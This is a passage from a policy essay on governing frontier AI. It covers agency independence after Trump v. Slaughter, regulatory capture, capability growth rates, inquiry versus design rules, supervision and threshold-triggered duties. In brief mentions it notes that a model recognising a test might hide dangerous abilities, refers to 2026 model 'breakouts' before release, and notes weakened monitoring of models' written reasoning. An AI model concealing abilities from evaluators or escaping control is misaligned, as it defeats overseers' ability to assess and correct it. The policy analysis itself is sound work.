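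### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The FTC once had more protection from the president than CAISI has. Its commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners. He told one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and she sued.

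In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates and judges companies, and takes them to court, and that the president, to whom the Constitution gives this power, must be able to fire the people who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected the commissioners.

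Under the ruling, the president can lawfully replace FTC commissioners, who vote on 6(b) studies and authorise investigations, for opening an inquiry he dislikes or refusing one he wants. The ruling doesn't change what the FTC can ask a company, or the First Amendment limits that protected Media Matters. But a developer that receives a demand, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in October, now has more reason to wonder whether its conduct or its politics prompted the demand.

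Republicans said the Supreme Court's decision to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* would make government more accountable to voters, while Democrats and some former agency officials feared it would politicise regulation in areas such as product safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The majority countered that independence never kept agencies out of politics, because it mostly gave Congress more influence over them. Companies should expect policy to swing more often when the presidency changes hands, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026). The firm adds that the Court did not decide whether the ruling affects agencies' earlier decisions, so companies may try to use it to challenge existing orders.

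The opinion may leave one opening for information powers. The U.S. Supreme Court said that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely assist Congress, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could perhaps set up a body that studied AI developers and reported to legislators but made no rules and imposed no penalties. The president might then be unable to fire its head. GAO already works roughly like this.

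It is unclear whether an independent body could force a private company to answer its questions. The Court did not address this, but it counted the FTC's investigations of whether companies obey the law as executive. A design regulator could not be independent, because the Court considers the power to make binding rules "executive through and through".

### Which safeguards have been tested

The most rigorous evidence on capture concerns outside auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial there with 473 factories and published the results in 2013. In the treatment group, officials assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some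 of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The trial tested a package of changes, so it can't show which one mattered most. Under the White House accord, developers hire their own safety auditors, and the trial does suggest that this is a weakness. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading, although a second team could rerun a sample of the tests.

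The evidence on whistleblowers is encouraging but less direct. A 2010 study of 216 large American corporate frauds by Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees brought 41% of the cases in health care to light, but only 14% in other industries. In health care, the law often lets employees claim a share of the money the government recovers. Protection from dismissal may therefore achieve less than protection with a reward, and SB 53 offers no reward. Nobody has yet measured whether its protections lead AI employees to report more. The Boeing survey suggests why such laws are needed, and Congress extended whistleblower protection to aircraft makers' employees only after the crashes.

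Giving several agencies access helps only if each one makes its own judgement. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, so having many of them did not prevent the first crash. They became useful when they grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, and European and Canadian officials later reviewed Boeing's changes themselves. Something similar happened in AI on a small scale when AISI published its results in December 2026 although CAISSI had stopped, so the public still had some government testing. But a developer could still end AISI's access before release.

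Publication duties make capture easier to detect, though not necessarily less common. Tran and colleagues could study AI comments because federal agencies have to post most of them, but they needed a freedom of information request to get another 146. CAISSI's silence shows how unreliable publication is when the agency can choose whether to publish. A duty to publish test results after a fixed delay, with dangerous details removed, would at least make any suppression visible.

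Cooling-off periods are the least tested of these safeguards in AI. US law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but it doesn't stop them from joining a company that the agency tests. A longer ban that also covered such jobs would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But it would make it harder for institutes to recruit the people they need from a small group of specialists, most of whom can earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

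## Keeping pace with AI: when to inquire and when to prescribe

Even a regulator free from capture can act too late. AI changes faster than most regulated products, so a careful study or sensible rule may address technology that companies have already replaced. Information powers usually produce results sooner than design mandates, but a company can answer every question without changing its product.

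### How far AI moves while officials work

METR's "time horizon" is a rough measure of the problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. At that rate, a procedure that takes *m* months spans *m* ÷ 3.6 doublings.

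| Procedure | Duration | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for answering the FTC's chatbot orders | 45 days | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| CMA's first review of foundation models | About 4 months | 1.1 | 2 times |
| EU nudification ban, from Parliament's announcement to the start of the ban | Under 11 months | 3 | 8 times |
| UK market study, at the legal limit | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
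| EU high-risk duties, from the AI Act's entry into force to December 2027 | 40 months | 11 | 2,200 times |
| FTC social media study | 45 months | 12.5 | 5,800 times |

The 45-day deadline covers only the companies' answers. By early December 2026, almost fifteen months and about four doublings after the FTC sent the chatbot orders, there was no sign of a report. An inquiry is fast only if someone uses its results quickly. Design rules aren't always slow. The EU banned nudification apps in less time than the CMA may spend on one market study.

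The longest spans assume that the rate held throughout, which it didn't during the FTC's study. In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the study still spanned six or seven doublings.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on METR's tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but comparing speeds requires only the doubling time.

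The trend is harder to interpret outside METR's tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Models also lag where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

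In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

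Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read the last column of the table literally, but it is a weaker defense of slow procedures. Even if the abilities that worry regulators doubled only once a year, they would have doubled almost four times during the FTC's social media study.

How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on what it requires. A duty to be able to shut down one's own model would make as much sense after ten doublings as before, while a duty to use a particular filter might be out of date within two.

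### What an inquiry is worth

Speed is only part of the choice between inquiring and prescribing. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

A legislature is considering a design rule that has an even chance of fitting the technology. If the rule fits, it is worth 100. If it doesn't, it does 60 worth of harm, perhaps by forcing companies to spend money on a useless safeguard. Doing nothing is worth 0. On average, adopting the rule now is worth:

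0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

The legislature could order an inquiry first. The inquiry costs 5, and the harm that occurs in the meantime costs 15. If the inquiry always finds the truth, the legislature adopts the rule only when it fits, and inquiring first is worth:

0.5 × 100 − 5 − 15 = 30

Real inquiries make mistakes. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the rule fits. The legislature then misses a fifth of the good rules and adopts a fifth of the bad ones:

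0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 − 5 − 15 = 14

That is worse than adopting the rule at once. If the inquiry is right a fraction *a* of the time, its value is:

50*a* − 30(1 − *a*) − 20 = 80*a* − 50

This equals 20 when *a* is 0.875, so the inquiry is worth the wait only if it is right more than 87.5% of the time. That is a demanding standard for a study of a technology that its own developers don't fully understand.

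Greater harm during the delay can reverse the result. If that harm is 30 instead of 15, even a perfect inquiry is worth only 15, and the legislature should act now. With perfect information, the two options are equal when the harm is 25. A slower inquiry allows more harm while it runs, and its findings are less accurate by the time anyone uses them.

Whether to wait also depends on how likely the rule is to fit. With the original costs and a perfect inquiry, waiting is better only if that chance is below two-thirds. It was well above two-thirds for stability control by the time NHTSA required it, but it is probably below that for most proposals for making general-purpose models safe.

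The example also assumes that a bad rule is hard to undo. If the legislature could repeal it quickly, so that the loss from a mistake was 20 instead of 60, adopting the rule now would be worth 40, more than even a perfect inquiry. An expiry date can therefore make early action more attractive. The interlock case suggests that Congress can quickly remove an unpopular design rule, but few rules inconvenience so many people every day.

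Nobody can estimate these quantities for AI with much confidence, but they do show where people disagree. Those who want to inquire first think that rules written today would often misfire and then be hard to remove, while supporters of immediate mandates think that waiting is dangerous or that more study won't settle much.

### Gathering information now and restricting later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) firmly favor inquiry. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time learning how to regulate. They argue that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. They think nobody can yet say which risks such systems will pose, but that governments will have to oversee any technology with large military uses. A competent agency takes years to build, so the work has to begin before anyone knows exactly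 what the agency will need to do.

They would start with confidential reports to a federal agency and public safety documents, and later add independent audits. They also want broader protection for whistleblowers, because SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose work involves catastrophic risks. They would also have governments test more models and hire more experts than current laws require.

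Winter and Bullock would spend public money on this almost without limit, even if most of it were wasted, but they want to avoid any real harm to innovation. They calculate that the Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the government's follow-up questions, but the total burden would still have been small for companies of this size.

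They have some historical support. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required manufacturers to put copy controls in digital audio recorders. Personal computers, which the requirement didn't cover, soon became a common way to copy music, and the law was mostly obsolete almost from the start. Winter and Bullock contrast this with the government's light regulation of the early internet, which they think has held up better.

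Their plan is less convincing on what happens once the government has learned something. Gathering information often changes little without the power to act on it. None of the FTC's recent technology studies clearly led to a new rule, and Parliament took almost four years to pass the law that the CMA recommended after its advertising study. Winter and Bullock observe that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. They use the figure to argue that Congress shouldn't block state AI laws before it has a replacement, but it is also a reason to doubt that Congress would restrict AI promptly when the need became clear.

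They favour flexible legal authorities, but few of their specific proposals would let an official stop or change a product. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. As evidence, they cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they believe officials misused national security powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

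Refusing to create a power doesn't ensure that the government will act with restraint, though the fear of creating one is reasonable. In June 2026 the government had no law designed for withdrawing a dangerous model, so it used export controls, without published criteria. A narrow power with conditions and a right of appeal might have been safer for everyone, including Anthropic.

Two readers made useful comments on Bullock's shorter version of the argument. One thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the option that governments had preserved. The other doubted that an agency could keep the necessary experts now that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Bullock (2026) accepts that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and can't promise that officials will never abuse new powers. He still expects companies to prefer a competent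 regulator to an ignorant one if the public suddenly demands action.

### Starting with principles

A legislature can also act now but keep its first requirements general. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use speed limits to explain the difference between rules and principles. A rule forbids driving above 70 miles per hour, while a principle requires driving at a reasonable speed. For AI, a principle might require models to be safe and secure, and a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities under a specified protocol.

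Rules specify what companies must do, and compliance is easy to check. But they become outdated quickly and encourage evasion. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests but not on the road. A principle stays relevant longer, and the company has to work out how to meet it. This creates uncertainty for the company and more work for the regulator, which must judge each case and may treat similar companies differently.

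Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely monitoring how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. As officials learn which practices work, they would turn more of the principles into rules. This advice rests on several assumptions, including that safety practices are still immature and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better from the start if these assumptions are wrong.

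Two of those assumptions look doubtful. The first is that officials with little expertise can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since marking an exam is easier than setting one, but NHTSA's staff overlooked important evidence they already had about GM's ignition switch. The second is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. OpenAI and Google surely can, but a start-up with one lawyer may not be able to.

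The EU's rules for high-risk AI show how the transition can go wrong. The technical standards meant to make the rules specific came late, so the EU postponed the rules too. California's SB 53 took effect on time, but it leaves developers to define much of their own conduct and provides little of the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues consider essential.

Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulation began with very detailed rules and became more principle-based over time. Experience may show officials which rules they no longer need, as well as which ones to write.

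### Supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills uses "supervision" to mean giving officials strong information powers and discretion to act on what they find. Banks and nuclear plants are already under this kind of close oversight. Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and observe internal meetings.

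At first they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They could also learn about models that companies use only internally. Incident laws and pre-release tests often miss those models, even though several of the 2026 breakouts happened before the models involved were released.

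The Federal Reserve gives some idea of the scale. In 2014 it had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. They read frequent reports on each bank's business and risks, met its managers regularly and examined selected subjects in depth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by stationing inspectors at every US nuclear plant. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, which suggests that supervisors don't have to be based at the company.

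Supervising five AI developers with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 100 people. Assuming each person costs $300,000 a year, the total would be $22.5 million to $30 million a year. That is two to three times the entire budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but very little compared with what the developers spend. Bank supervisors often charge their costs to the banks, and an AI supervisor could similarly charge the developers.

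Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors studied banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks that many of them shared. Since then they have done more to examine the same subject across several banks, and to test how each would cope with a crisis elsewhere. An obvious subject for AI supervisors to compare would be how developers monitor their models. If most developers do this by reading the models' written reasoning, the trend that AISI reported in December 2026 weakens monitoring at all of them at once.

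Some of the experience doesn't transfer well to AI. AI has no accepted equivalent of a bank's capital ratio or a nuclear engineer's estimate of the probability of damage to a reactor core, so two competent supervisors might look at the same model and disagree. They would also depend on the developer to sort and explain most of the evidence, because no team of 20 could read everything that a large company produces.

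Even officials who have both knowledge and power may not act, as the many unresolved warnings at Silicon Valley Bank showed. A regulator with supervisory powers can't blame its inaction on a lack of authority, but it may still be tempted to be lenient.

Companies also find it hard to predict how a supervisor will use its discretion. A developer may not know what will satisfy its supervisor, or whether a competitor was treated more leniently. Wills acknowledges that decisions could be arbitrary or biased, and that a supervisor with access to trade secrets would be an attractive target for hackers. The concern about bias is greater in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president could remove an FTC-style supervisor who declined to favour an ally.

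Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other approach can work, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Wills believes frontier AI meets these conditions. The stakes are probably high enough, but it is early to say that nothing else can work, because the first American reporting law has been in force for less than a year.

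### Regulating companies instead of models

Any of these systems must define whom it covers. Most current laws start with the computing power used to train a model, and that measure is becoming less reliable.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 to show how a threshold based on training compute can miss a capable model. Released in September 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 veto, o1 improved on earlier models largely by reasoning for longer before it answered, which uses computing power after training. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming.

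A developer can stay under a training threshold in other ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. It also finds that current thresholds do not address computing power used after training. A law's wording can also become dated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the AI Act regulates "models", while much of the risk may come from agents and larger systems that combine a model with other software.

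Even counting the computation is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and had to be restarted. If one model designs a more efficient successor, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the first model's training counts towards the second's. If California and New York answered these questions differently, the same model might be covered in one state but not the other.

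Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They note that American law often takes this approach in finance, where products change quickly and one failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky. Drug law focuses on each product because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

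This approach would also cover risks that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a company's valuable training method, or the company might run hundreds of small models that together can do what none could do alone. A rule about the company's security or internal controls could address both.

A spending threshold can also miss capable developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system, which came close to the best American models in early 2025. Winter and Bullock cite this to show how quickly SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have become obsolete. The $6 million figure excludes DeepSeek's other research, but an efficient newcomer could still spend well below $1 billion in total. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that a company-level threshold could also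 catch a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan reduce that risk by counting only spending on general-purpose AI.

The California report advises against using computing power as the only threshold but says it has advantages, because officials can estimate it before training and sometimes check it with the data centre. A spending threshold would also cover well-funded start-ups with no sales yet, which SB 53's revenue threshold mostly misses.

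Another option is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That definition adjusts as the technology improves, but at the current pace, a system a year behind could have about a tenth of the leader's time horizon.

### When harm cannot be undone

Waiting for information makes sense only if the government can still act on it when it arrives. That is not always possible with AI. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have copied it, or retrieve weights that a foreign government has stolen.

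Some people conclude that governments should forbid risky development until companies prove it safe. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, because authoritarian states would continue development. They add that advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so delay could also cause a catastrophe. This is a fair argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against a short pause before a particular irreversible step, because such a pause would delay the benefits much less.

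*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a mathematical case for something in between. In its model, people learn about a technology by expanding its use and by letting time pass. They learn more from expansion, but nobody can reverse it. Waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. A company controls the expansion and may know more than the regulator. It also cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success.

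The regulator sets a maximum scale *Lₜ* for each period *t*. The company's actual scale, *ℓₜ*, must satisfy:

*ℓₜ* ≤ *Lₜ*

The regulator chooses *Lₜ* by working out how far it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows so far. It revises the limit as evidence arrives, but never sets it below a scale the technology has already reached. The company may always expand more slowly, and might if it has private evidence of danger.

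Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee across all the private knowledge and motives that the model allows. The difficult part of the proof is showing that when a company chooses to go slower than the limit, society is never worse off than if the company had expanded at the regulator's own pace. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

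The result depends on strong simplifications. The model has only one company, so it doesn't cover a race between rivals or countries. It treats the technology as either good or bad and describes its scale with a single number. A real regulator would have to decide whether that number meant users, computing power or something else, and then enforce the limit. But the model shows that a single policy can combine inquiry and restriction, with the limit changing after each new finding.

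### Rules triggered by findings

A legislature can get something similar by passing a rule now that takes effect only after a specified finding. AI developers already make voluntary promises in this form, called if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a model could meaningfully help a novice create and use a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would strengthen security, monitor the model in real time, and limit how people can use it.

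This approach is attractive because people can agree on the response without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks such a model is decades away loses little by accepting the condition. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes this point about timing and calls for governments to be able to verify and enforce developers' commitments.

A statutory version would have to name the finding, the body that makes it, the developer's duty and the time allowed for compliance and appeal. It would address the complaint that gathering information does not lead to action, because the power to act would already exist. It would also limit discretion, since a company could read the conditions in advance. Executive Order 14409 lacks this advantage because its threshold is secret.

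Advance drafting also saves time. If it reduces the loss due to delay from 15 to 5 in the worked example, an inquiry that is right 80% of the time is worth 24 instead of 14, which is more than the immediate mandate's 20. The accuracy needed to break even falls from 87.5% to 75%.

Triggered rules have a serious flaw. If finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to any law whose coverage depends on a model's dangerous properties. Compulsory testing by outsiders would help, although a model that recognises the test might hide the ability. A law could also require safeguards unless the developer can rule the ability out. Several companies voluntarily did something like this in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

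Triggers also make timing less predictable than the fixed dates that the EU chose for its high-risk duties.

Another weakness of voluntary commitments is that the company can rewrite them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no outside body could object when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways some observers thought weakened it. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to the updated text of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The company cited the difficulty of acting alone. A law that also bound its competitors would remove much of that difficulty, at least within one country.

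Events in November 2026 showed how much it matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and relied on the public version of the findings.

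METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also reported that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

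Anthropic may well have a sound reason for the redactions, but they leave outsiders unable to check whether the threshold has been crossed. A government body with the power to compel access could read the full evidence without publishing it, as NHTSA does with Tesla's crash narratives. It would still have to interpret evidence on which specialists disagree, and a law would need to specify what happens while the disagreement lasts.
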